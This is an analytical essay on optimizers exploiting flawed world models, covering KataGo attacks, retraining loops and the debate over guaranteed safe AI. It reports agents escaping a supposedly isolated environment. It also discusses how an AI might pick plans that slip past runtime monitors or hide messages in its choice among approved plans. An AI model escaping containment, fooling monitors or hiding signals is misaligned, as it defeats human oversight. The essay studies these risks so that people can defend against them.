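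KataGo's confidence gave little warning. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses during years of public use. Their simple handwritten attacks also did poorly against the patched program. Ordinary use and weak searches both missed an error that a stronger search could exploit in every game.

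Testing with known exploits was misleading too. After the developer added ring positions to 0.08% of KataGo's training games, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, which suggested that the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computation on a single graphics processor), and it won 47% of its games. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated exploit against the December 2023 version that gets KataGo to give away two stones. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

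Even a strong search for exploits can miss one that exists. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker for about 1,400 GPU-days against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defense. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another attacker, trained as the next step in the series of rounds, won 42% at 65,536 positions. A tester who saw only the first attacker's results might have thought that KataGo was nearly safe if it searched enough positions.

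Tseng and colleagues therefore also report how much computation each attack needed. The fresh attacker used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, and the one from the series used 26%. Testers of a world model could also report how much computation their searches used, so that an operator could compare it with the computation used by the optimizer that will later rely on the model.

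### How far Go resembles a world model

KataGo models the game's dynamics exactly, because the rules determine what follows from each move. Its errors are in its learned judgments of which moves are good and who is winning. These errors are more like the false value estimates that ruined policies even with perfect dynamics than like a missing equation for overheating.

The attacker also trained specifically to beat KataGo. An optimizer looking for profitable charging schedules, by contrast, encounters a model's errors only where they raise the predicted profit or help a profitable schedule pass the check. It might therefore take longer to find an exploit, or never find one.

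Other differences make the problem harder for world models. In Go, an attacker can play as many games as its computers allow, and the rules determine who won each one. With a model of a physical system, an optimizer can still run a million rollouts and exploit an error without any physical trials. But testers need a physical trial to confirm the error, and they may be able to run only a hundred.

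Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should also be an easy case for robustness, because the attacker can make only legal moves and KataGo learned by playing against itself. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates don't predict how often optimizers will exploit a world model.

### Adversarial tests of world models

Some recent tests attack a world model through its inputs. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) altered the observations that a small learned model received, so that the disturbance persisted in its later predictions. The reported amplification was 2.26 for one type of model and only 0.65 for a substitute for a more random type. Further training on altered observations reduced the higher figure by 59.5%. These tests are relevant to an attacker who can tamper with a grid's sensors,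 but they don't search for plans that the model gets wrong when its sensors work normally.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang and colleagues (not the group that attacked KataGo), covers many more attacks. It divides a system that uses a world model into six stages, from collecting data to updating the model, and lists an attack on each. Its overview table lists only one work for evaluating the first three stages, which include the predictions themselves, and that work is on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Like average accuracy, calibration can be good on ordinary days even if the model is badly wrong about rapid switching. The survey concludes that accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, and recommends measurements that connect a model's errors to the whole system's behavior.

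Research on driving simulators often lacks such measurements as well. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% report some procedure for measuring the gap between simulation and reality or for validating a way to reduce it. But only 61 report more than one kind of metric (sensor and perception accuracy, the driving system's behavior, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). Measuring only how realistic the images look doesn't show whether unrealistic images change how the car drives. Even using several kinds of metric doesn't show that one discrepancy caused another.

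Lambertenghi and colleagues also classify each study's test scenarios by source, such as fixed lists, simulation or recordings of real traffic. They have no separate category for scenarios that testers chose because the simulator was likely to get them wrong, so readers can't tell from the review how often testers do this.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* comes closer to testing for exploitation, because it counted how often further search in a learned model replaced a working plan with a failing one. Researchers could test a verifier the same way by counting how many of the plans that pass the model's check violate the specification on the reference, then repeating the count with stronger searches.

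## Does retraining on discovered exploits remove them?

When a trial exposes an error in a world model, the operator can add the results to the training data and refit the model. ME-TRPO and WoVR both do this in a loop, improving a policy in the current model, running it in the real environment, and then refitting the model with the new recordings included.

Suppose the optimizer proposes rapid switching, and the grid's batteries overheat in the trial. The data now include overheating, so the refitted model can predict it, and rapid switching no longer looks profitable. The optimizer then picks the schedule that ranks highest in the new model, and that schedule may exploit a different error.

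### Why data from the new policy are worth more

In an earlier example, rapid switching made up one in 100,000 recorded steps, while the optimizer's policy switched rapidly half the time. If each step lasts a minute, the new policy will produce 1,000 examples of rapid switching in about 33 hours, compared with about 190 years for operators who carry on as before. The batteries may fail before the new policy produces that many.

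Ross and Bagnell proved this advantage formally. Their bound for a model fitted only once contains two ratios, c_π̂ and c_π′, which compare how often a policy takes a given action in a given situation with how often that pair appears in the data. For the chosen policy, this ratio (c_π̂) can be very large. In their loop, half of each round's new data comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's flights. The current policy's ratio to that round's data is therefore at most 2, so a model that is badly wrong about the policy's usual steps will also have a large error on the new data.

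Let K be a policy's expected total cost. After N rounds, the average cost of the policies tried, K_avg, satisfies

K_avg − K(π′) ≤ e + c_π′ · γCh² · (ε_best + r_N)

for any other policy π′. As before, C is the range of possible costs per step and h is the effective horizon. The term e is how much better π′ does than the chosen policies within their models, averaged over the rounds. ε_best is the average error of the single model that best fits the data from all the rounds. The last term, r_N, arises because the operator has to choose each round's policy before that round's data exist. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many rounds halve it.

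The guarantee no longer includes the ratio c_π̂, but it still has conditions. The exploration data must cover what a good policy would do, or c_π′ will be large. The planner must find a nearly optimal policy in each model. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the loop may perform poorly with a weaker planner. The fitting method must make r_N shrink, and some model of the chosen type must fit all the data.

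If no such model exists, the engineers can find out from the error on the combined data. Either the loop finds good policies, or that error stays high and they need a better type of model.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter, which stood in for the real one. All the methods collected the same amount of data per round. The loop learned to hover well with each of three kinds of exploration data, while fitting a model only to a growing set of exploration data worked with just one kind. A version of the loop that used expert flights only in the first round improved at first and then stalled. Continuing to add exploration data matters because a model that can't fit all the data may otherwise become less accurate on the exploration data as it fits the current policy's data.

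However, the policy with the highest predicted reward isn't always the best one for collecting data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) compared it with a data-collection policy trained with a critic, a network that guides the policy toward informative transitions. Simulators built with the critic-guided policy's data matched the target environment substantially more closely than those built from reward-seeking data alone.

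### Twenty flaws and twenty failures

The guarantee limits an average over many rounds, so it permits failures in individual rounds. Suppose a grid model has 20 separate flaws, and each makes a different harmful schedule look more profitable than any safe one. The optimizer picks the harmful schedule with the highest predicted profit, the trial causes a blackout, and refitting the model repairs only that flaw. Another harmful schedule then ranks first, so the operator has 20 blackouts before the first successful trial.

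If each blackout costs £1 million, the average loss is £1 million per round after 20 rounds, £20,000 after 1,000 rounds and £200 after 100,000 rounds. The average approaches zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the total damage is still £20 million.

Testing several schedules at once would shorten the process but wouldn't reduce the number of failures. There would be fewer failures if each repair fixed more than one flaw. For example, if the 20 flaws had only four causes, such as heat, and each repair fixed every flaw with the same cause, the operator could fix all 20 after four failures. But the operator doesn't know how many flaws there are. After 19 blackouts and 19 repairs, the model's predictions for ordinary days may look excellent, but the next trial will still fail because one flaw remains.

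Successful trials before a repair are only weak evidence about how the system will perform afterwards, because the optimizer may choose a different plan once the model has been refitted. The operator therefore has to restart the count of successful trials after each repair.

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee also covers the best policy from all the rounds, since the best can't be worse than the average, but identifying it takes more real trials. The last policy often does equally well, but the guarantee covers it only if the policies converge on visiting similar situations.

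Failures are acceptable when they do little harm. A robot arm that misses a cup can try again a minute later, but an operator can't undo a blackout, and nobody can run another round of retraining after an accident that destroys the system. Even when failures do no damage, people may lose patience. The physicists who patched their carbon model gave up when the optimizer exploited it again.

### Simulators corrected with robot data

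Robots are a good test of the retraining loop because most of their failures do little damage. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) used it to adjust the settings of a randomized simulator. Their method, SimOpt, trains a policy in many versions of the simulator and runs it three times on the physical robot. It then simulates the same policy under thousands of settings and shifts the randomization toward those that best reproduce the robot's recorded movements. A limit on KL divergence keeps each shift small.

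In one task, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. It missed at first and came closer after one round of corrections. After two rounds, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. In another task, the robot at first pushed too hard on a drawer handle with one finger, which forced its gripper open. After one round of corrections, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials. Before these trials, the corrections required only six real attempts for the peg and three for the drawer.

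Two fitted settings can together reproduce the recorded movements even if both are wrong. Chebotar and colleagues found that more damping could offset too much compliance (give) in the robot's joints. A later policy that moves differently might expose the error.

A learned correction can go further than adjusting settings, which can't add a missing effect such as overheating. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual form as

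f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a),

where f_sim is the simulator's prediction for situation s and action a, and g is a neural network trained on the remaining error. This could account for some missing physics, but g can use only the information in s and a. If s doesn't include battery temperature, g can't distinguish a hot battery from a cool one.

*ASAP* (2025), by Gao, Xiao and colleagues, corrects the actions sent to the simulator instead. They trained policies to copy athletic human movements, ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, and recorded the results with motion capture. They then trained a second network to adjust each action so that the simulator reproduced the recordings. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the robot can jump in simulation but not in reality, and the network learns to weaken the leg movements in the simulator. They trained the policies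 further in the corrected simulator, then ran them on the robot without the correction.

The corrected policies followed the intended movements more accurately than policies trained by adjusting or randomizing the simulator's settings. But the simulator still calculates every result, so changing an action can only produce outcomes that some action already produces in the simulator. The correction can make a motor act weaker, but it can't make a battery shut down if no action in the simulator does so. *Contact-UAN* (2026) similarly corrects the robot's commands and leaves the simulator's contact physics unchanged.

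*WEVO* (2026) reports what can happen without enough correction. It trained policies for a robot that moves around while handling objects and tested each policy 20 times on each of three physical tasks.

| How the policy trained | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a fixed simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Directly on real attempts | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| In a video model that used the same real attempts (best method) | 85% | 75% | 65% |

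Training in the fixed simulator made the policy worse than imitation on all three tasks. *WEVO* describes this as consistent with the policy exploiting the remaining differences between simulated and real images. However, the comparison changes the type of model as well as the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

### Video models retrained on the policy's own attempts

A learned video model has no fixed equations, so retraining it on new recordings can in principle change any of its predictions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the use of such models has expanded from checking proposed actions to training policies, and now to improving the model and policy together.

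Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, built a loop of this kind for a robot arm. Existing video models often predicted success when the gripper narrowly missed, so the team trained theirs on near misses as well as successes. Without the near misses, the model's video showed the correct outcome 54% of the time on a physical task, down from 90%. A policy that is almost good enough produces many near misses, which is one reason its recordings are useful for training.

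After the policy had improved by practicing in the world model, Liu and colleagues ran it on the robot, added its attempts to the data and retrained the model. The policy then practiced again in the retrained model. The table shows how many of 30 physical attempts succeeded.

| Policy | Place a cup on a plate | Push a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4 (13.3%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| After the first round | 11 (36.7%) | 12 (40.0%) |
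| After the second round | 15 (50.0%) | 16 (53.3%) |

Each round of practice started from the imitation-trained policy, so the second gain didn't come from training the first round's policy for longer. But with 30 attempts per task, the difference between the two rounds could be due to chance. The improvement over imitation is much clearer.

Liu and colleagues also report that the first round's policy learned to move in front of the cube because the model predicted the results of that movement inaccurately. After they added the policy's real attempts to the training data, the model handled such cases better, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

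Liu and colleagues didn't compare the improved policy's recordings with an equal number of new ones from the old policy. WoVR did, and found that the improved policy's recordings helped about four times as much. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether the optimizer eventually stops finding new exploits. After two rounds, Liu and colleagues' robot still failed in about half its attempts.

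### Asking people which prediction is more realistic

*RENEW* aims to repair a model without new trials. People who can't demonstrate a task may still recognize an impossible prediction, such as an agent passing through a wall, so the method has a person compare two sequences predicted by the model and choose the more realistic one.

People comparing routes have to be asked which is more realistic rather than which is more successful. If a maze model lets an agent pass through a wall, a person asked which route is better might choose the shortcut and so reinforce the exploit.

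The method repeats these steps:

1. Train several networks and measure where their predictions disagree.
2. Generate predictions from starting points chosen mostly where disagreement is high.
3. Ask which prediction in each pair is more realistic.
4. Adjust the model to make the preferred prediction more likely relative to the other, then measure the disagreement again.

If the model gives two sequences the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the training formula uses p₁/(p₁ + p₂) as the chance that a person will prefer the first. For example, if the model gives a move through a wall a probability of 40% and a move that stops at the wall 10%, the formula predicts an 80% chance that a person will prefer the move through the wall. When the person chooses the move that stops at the wall, training shifts probability away from the impossible move.

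With 1,600 labels from questions directed toward disagreement, average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 96.5% for models of 5 × 5 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% for models of 20 × 20 mazes. Labels for predictions from random starting points raised it to 89.7% and 93.2%, respectively, so targeting disagreement helped less on the larger mazes.

The repaired models still got about one prediction in 20 wrong on the 20 × 20 mazes. If the errors were independent, a random route of 40 moves would avoid all of them only about 12% of the time. An optimizer looking for shortcuts could run into errors much more often. *RENEW* measured the repaired models' accuracy but didn't train any policies in them, so it didn't measure how much exploitation remained.

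Labels are also a poor substitute for observations when a model is trained from scratch. It took about a million labels to match the error of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. At five seconds per label, one person would need almost 1,400 hours to produce a million, compared with a little over two hours for the 1,600 used in the repair.

In these experiments, a program that knew the correct outcome chose whichever prediction was closer to it, so the labels contained none of the mistakes that human judges would make. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the method can work with a reliable judge.

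People are least reliable on errors like overheating, because a predicted battery temperature that is ten degrees too low looks normal on a chart. An operator who has never seen rapid switching might judge the correct prediction less realistic, and the label would then strengthen the error. *RENEW* explicitly targets obvious violations rather than subtle physics. Both predictions in a pair also come from the model, so if the model almost never predicts overheating, the person may never get to choose a prediction that shows it.

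### Repairs that damage other predictions

Fitting a model to new data can make it less accurate elsewhere. The battery described earlier warms by x + 0.005x³ degrees when it switches x times an hour. Engineers fit a straight line to records of one and two switches an hour. A trial at 20 switches an hour then warms the battery by 60 degrees, and they refit the line to all three points.

| Switches per hour | Actual warming | Line before the trial | Line after the trial |
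|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2° | 2° | 6° |
| 10 | 15° | 10° | 30° |
| 20 | 60° | 20° | 60° |
| 30 | 165° | 31° | 89° |

The new line is right at 20 switches an hour but predicts three times the real warming at 2 switches an hour. The engineers can see this error in their records, which should lead them to try a curve. They have no record at 30 switches, where the line still predicts far too little warming. If the batteries shut down after 100 degrees of warming, the repaired model will still approve 30 switches an hour.

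Further training can overwrite what a neural network learned before. In *RENEW*'s tests on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 labels for predictions from random starting points raised the model's average error by about 14%. Directing the labeling toward disagreement lowered it by about 32%. But on two simple control tasks with continuous motion, random starting points gave better results when each label came from comparing two predictions. *VLAW* (2026), another training loop for robot policies and video models, trains on new recordings together with a large original data set to keep the model's coverage broad.

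Mixing old data into the retraining set preserves the world model's accuracy only in the situations those data cover. To detect damage elsewhere, an operator would have to repeat earlier tests after every retraining, including the trials that exposed past exploits.

Even a repair that does no damage corrects only the errors the optimizer has found so far. A later optimizer that can switch the batteries faster could find the repaired line's error at 30 switches on its first search. Similarly, newly trained attackers beat KataGo after its developer had retrained it.

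The optimizer's goal can change too. Suppose a flaw in the grid model hides the damage that night charging causes, but night charging is unprofitable at today's prices. The retraining loop can run for years without testing that flaw. If a new tariff makes electricity cheap at night, the same optimizer will start to choose night charging, and the flaw will first be tested on the real grid.

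## Does strong optimization defeat safety guarantees based on world models?

Most of the defenses described so far make exploitation rarer or less harmful, but a stronger optimizer can still weaken them. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI aim for a guarantee that holds however strong the optimizer is. If the world model is a sound over-approximation and the verifier checks every outcome the model allows, no plan that passes the check can violate the specification.

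### The proof

Write W(s, a) for the set of states that can really follow when the controller takes action a in state s, and M(s, a) for the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every state s and action a.

Suppose the verifier has shown that every sequence of states the model allows under a policy π is acceptable. Any real sequence under π starts from a state the model allows. If the model allows the first t steps, it also allows the next one, because the next real state is in W(s, a) and therefore in M(s, a). By induction, the model allows the whole sequence, so the verifier has already shown that the sequence is acceptable.

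The optimizer only chooses π, and the proof holds for any π. Unlike the optimizer's curse or the limit for best-of-n sampling, the proof doesn't depend on the number of plans compared. A sound model can still lead an operator to pick the less profitable of two safe plans, but an unsafe plan can't pass verification.

The proof still holds if the model is sound only inside some region, as long as the verifier shows that no allowed sequence leaves it. The first real step outside would have to start inside the region, where the model's predictions include what really happens, so the verifier would have detected it. For models built on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification should also forbid the system from leaving the conditions where those laws are known to be accurate.

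A grid operator could therefore limit each battery to four switches an hour without needing to know what happens at 20. But the operator can only define the region using quantities in the model. If the model leaves out battery temperature, the region includes hot batteries as well as cool ones, and four switches an hour might be too many in a heatwave.

### What the model has to include

The dispute is therefore about soundness, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. They say the world model should cover every potential effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate these effects "if feasible".

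*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies mainly to two critics. One is Andrew Dickson, who argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed. They didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

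The other is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down co-authorship. In a comment under Ammann's response, he calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. Suppose a grid can supply 52 gigawatts and must keep two in reserve. Plans can pass if the model puts maximum demand at 48 gigawatts. But if the engineers raise that figure to 51 to be safe, no plan passes, and the operator has to run the grid without a guarantee.

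Even a model of a computer can be unsound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the best-known attack of this kind, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory over and over until bits in neighboring rows flip, although each read is harmless by itself. Ordinary models of a computer miss this because they assume that reading memory never changes it. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organization METR, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had wrongly assumed was isolated, but this incident was not a test of guaranteed safe AI.

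Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. Doing so requires predicting the world well, so they conclude that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to predict the results of only one harmful plan, while a sound model has to cover every plan the AI could propose. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network that nobody can read, in which case it doesn't give the verifier a model that people can check.

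### Accurate but not exact

Dickson also objects that a proof about the real world would need detailed measurements of its starting state. Ammann answers that this is true only of models that make exact predictions. If engineers know that each battery starts the day between 15 and 30 degrees, the verifier can check the plan for that whole range, and the guarantee then holds without a precise temperature measurement.

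The two also disagree about screening DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that a cautious screen needs much less, because it could reject any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, but a model can be too strict and still be sound.

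In the example, a model can leave out almost all of human biology and still support a proof, but the proof would cover only harm that requires a virus to enter cells. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar screening system to also stop the production of toxic chemicals, which can harm people without infecting anyone. Somebody has to list the ways a sequence could be harmful, and an AI that can identify one missing from the list could propose a harmful sequence that passes the screening.

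Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests avoiding the prediction. In his comment under the same essay, he proposes that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences that a biosafety board has already approved. The verifier then only has to look up each sequence on a list. The AI's extra knowledge helps it much less, because it can use that knowledge only to choose between approved sequences.

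A grid operator could do the same with a list of approved schedules. The operator would lose any new schedule the AI might have invented, and safety would still depend on the list being right. For example, two schedules could each be safe after a cool night but overheat the batteries if the AI ran one straight after the other.

Omohundro also uses the critics' premise to argue for proofs. He expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness in the systems around them, so he concludes that anything without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make soundness easier to achieve, because an AI that can find every weakness can also find the ones that the model omits.

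### People in the model

Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI should be able to handle systems that can model and exploit human psychology. A reader of her essay asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows people to do anything, it allows the grid's operators to switch off the reserve, and no plan passes verification. If it allows less, its builders are claiming that nothing the AI does could persuade people to act outside the model's limits.

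Another reader suggested measuring how much information the AI sends people. The model could assume that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate anyone, and people could stop using the AI once it has sent them N bits. The same reader noted that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits in a year. An AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

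Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. She thinks it can work where individual differences average out. Suppose a million homes each have an electric car that is equally likely to be charging at two kilowatts or not charging. If the homes act independently, total demand will almost always be within five megawatts of one gigawatt.

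But a controller can make the homes act together. If it sends all of them the same low price at six o'clock and every car starts charging, demand doubles to two gigawatts. This is a practical concern for the *ARIA SAGEflex* project, which aims to coordinate millions of devices, including electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A sound model of such a system has to allow for every pattern of demand that its controllers could cause.

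### Monitors and backup controllers

If the model may be unsound, an operator can still use a runtime monitor that switches to a backup controller when the model's predictions fail. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if supporters really believed they had a guarantee.

The two are compatible because the proof shows only that a plan is safe if the model is sound, and the monitor checks for evidence that it isn't. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the model is sound for today's plan. Even with a perfect proof, the chance of harm could be as high as 1%. If the monitor and backup would prevent nine out of ten of the remaining failures, that limit falls to 0.1%. But Hatfield-Dodds has a point, because the overall risk is still an estimate when neither the 99% nor the nine out of ten comes from a proof.

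Ammann describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler one stands by. It works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers use the model to find the recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe.
2. Before each action by the advanced controller, the verifier checks that every state that could follow is recoverable.
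3. If the check fails, the backup controller takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state.

The verifier only has to check the advanced controller a step or two ahead, not prove that it is safe in the long run. The long-term proof is about the backup controller, which can be a simple program that engineers have tested for years and that an optimizer can't change when it improves the advanced controller.

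However, the advanced controller determines the state the backup starts from. Suppose the backup relies on batteries for 30 minutes while the gas plants warm up. After a morning of rapid switching, the batteries are 80% charged but nearly hot enough to shut down. The model doesn't include temperature, so the verifier classifies the state as recoverable. When the backup takes over, the batteries fail after five minutes. Years of tests wouldn't have revealed this problem if the backup had always started with cool batteries.

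Whether an optimizer learns to avoid the monitor depends on how it searches. In a search inside the model, the model produces both the predictions and the measurements, so they always agree and the monitor never reacts. Such a search therefore doesn't favor plans that escape the monitor. If the optimizer learns from real profits, and each switch to the backup costs money, it will favor plans whose errors the monitor doesn't detect. An AI with more knowledge than the model contains could also choose such plans deliberately.

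A monitor can react only after something has gone wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) wants the verifier to withhold approval before then. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot has learned mostly from trips along the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is fast and safe, but the model's training data don't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep estimating the model's local error as new data arrive, and treat the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data about it. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested system. The proposal would also need a reliable detector of unfamiliar plans, which is hard to build.

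### Short guarantees

Dickson expects that any guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful. For example, a grid operator can approve a controller for an hour, then measure the state of the grid and approve the controller again only if a new check succeeds. If the check fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

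This helps because each check starts from new measurements, so prediction errors have less time to compound and the check can tolerate a larger model error. But the risk accumulates over the 8,760 hours in a year. If each hour is safe with a probability of 99.9%, and the hours are independent, the chance of a year without a failure is only about one in 6,400. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the hourly risk must be about one in 900,000.

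Checks that cover only a short period can also miss slow harm. If rapid switching damages the batteries a little every hour and they fail after a month, every hourly check can pass. Requiring that each hour end in a recoverable state helps only if the model includes the damage.

### Proofs that only one plan qualifies

An AI might also exploit its freedom to choose among plans that all pass verification. Suppose that at 20 moments in the day, the controller can either charge a battery or leave it alone, and both options are equally acceptable. That gives about a million acceptable schedules, so the AI's choice can carry 20 bits of information. An AI with harmful aims could use those bits to send a hidden message or to select the one schedule that will do damage.

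Ammann proposes that the verifier also require a proof that no other plan meets the requirements. The AI can then either supply that plan or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, a limit on the number of possible answers would give weaker protection.

Making the answer unique protects against the AI's choice of plan but not against errors in the model, and how the operator makes it unique matters a great deal. The obvious way is to ask for the most profitable plan that passes. In the earlier example of a million plans, the verifier cleared 900,000 safe plans and ten unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones were the most profitable, so the unique answer would be an unsafe plan. Even an honest AI would have to supply it, and the proof of uniqueness would be correct.

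The operator could instead put all the plans in a random order, keep the order secret until the AI has finished training, and ask for the first plan that passes. This answer is also unique, but it has only about a one in 90,000 chance of being unsafe. If the operator lets the AI choose among the first 1,024 plans that pass (ten bits of choice), an AI that can recognize unsafe plans will find one about 1.1% of the time. So uniqueness protects against the model's errors only if the operator also gives up most of the benefit of searching for profitable plans.

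The one-bit limit applies to each answer separately, so an AI that supplies or withholds a schedule every day controls 365 bits over a year.

### A proposer that knows more than the model

Ammann intends the approach only for domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and for AI systems that can't discover and exploit new laws of physics using just a computer. Those systems may still be capable of autonomous research or of copying themselves to other computers.

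The limit on the AI's ability rules out the worst case, in which no human expert could have written a sound model. But exploitation depends on the difference between what the AI knows and what the model includes, and that difference can be large even for an AI far below the limit. For example, the model might omit well-understood physics such as overheating.

Hatfield-Dodds sees a similar problem in how supporters argue. They choose closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but when discussing its importance they say that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, much of which works with natural language. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing the power grid and other infrastructure would reduce the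 damage a hostile AI could do.

Other AI systems could help close the knowledge gap. Ammann expects narrow systems to help experts write world models, for example by searching the scientific literature or producing surprising predictions that reveal a mistake. People would still check the finished model. She doesn't want to fully automate the work, because an AI with harmful aims could then deliberately put errors into the model.

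Dickson doubts that this help will arrive in time. He argues that AI is already good at finding proofs, but that the hardest parts are building the model and writing the specification, and an AI that could do those might itself be too dangerous. This objection has lost some force as AI systems have improved at research and programming. But the assistants still have to find every omission that matters, because the proposer can exploit any one they miss. Bengio and colleagues' cautious bound on harm has the same weakness, because it fails if nobody lists the true theory.

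### Searching for plans that an evaluator approves

Some critics think safety guarantees based on world models invite exploitation. In *Siren Worlds and the Perils of Over-Optimised Search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that has harmful aims but can only design future worlds and show them to people. If people approve of a world, it comes about exactly as shown. The AI can't lie about its designs, but it can choose which ones to present. It therefore looks for a "siren world", which seems irresistible but has terrible features that the people inspecting it don't notice.

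Armstrong uses the AI only to show that such worlds can exist. If they do, an ordinary search for the most attractive world can find one without any harmful intent. He recommends restricting the search or stopping at a world that is good enough.

In Armstrong's story, the predictions are right but people misjudge the outcome, so the error resembles a faulty specification. The same reasoning applies when the judgment is right and the predictions are wrong. For example, if a verifier's model omits overheating, rapid switching is a siren plan because it looks safe to the verifier but can cause overheating.

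In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Alex Turner argues against building agents that try to find plans an evaluator rates highly. A plan that fools the evaluator serves such an agent's aim as well as a good plan does, so the evaluator must not be fooled by any plan the agent can think of. Turner would rather have an agent that cares about the outcome itself. An agent that wanted a stable grid would gain nothing from a schedule that only looks stable. If it noticed that the model omitted overheating, it would still avoid rapid switching.

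Neither argument refutes the proof that no siren plan can pass if the model is sound and the specification is right. But the arguments show that when the proposer searches for plans that will be approved, even a small error in the model or specification could let a siren plan pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring a specification that a plan can satisfy completely. Once a plan keeps the voltage above its limit all day, the AI gains nothing by searching for one with a higher safety score. But the AI can still rank the plans that pass by profit, which can be enough to bring the unsafe ones to the top.

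Turner's alternative depends on giving an AI the right aims and knowing that it has them. Guaranteed safe AI is meant for cases where nobody can do that. Ammann describes it as a way to contain a powerful system and still get useful work from it, without having to change its goals. An operator could combine the two approaches, since a verifier with a few omissions is much safer if the AI isn't searching for them.

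### Changes to the Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds wrote that the approach was "vaporware" and that he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong. Another reader of Ammann's essay thought this unfair, because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects had just received funding.

Most of that funding came from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. The programme's original plan, published on the UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender, divided the work among three groups of researchers. One would build a language for world models and a platform for checking proofs. Another would use advanced AI to help experts write the models and to train autonomous systems. The third would show that a "gatekeeper" AI could keep an autonomous system within agreed limits in a critical real-world application. In April 2025, the University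 of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications. Oxford's own two projects were to study business processes and the power grid.

The second part of the plan, to give a single organization £18 million for the machine learning work, didn't go ahead. In an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed because he had come to think the programme would probably fund none of the applicants (ARIA, 2025). The last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to appear without a dedicated team.

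Dalrymple has since become an adviser, Ammann has replaced him as director, and the programme has narrowed its focus to mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

The stated reason for this change was the rapid progress of AI, not a failure to build sound models, so the change isn't evidence that the critics were right. But it does postpone the test they asked for. Before the change, one aim of the programme that Ammann now directs was to develop a theory for soundly over-approximating a wide range of domains. Software is among the easiest domains to over-approximate, because people wrote its rules and can read them.

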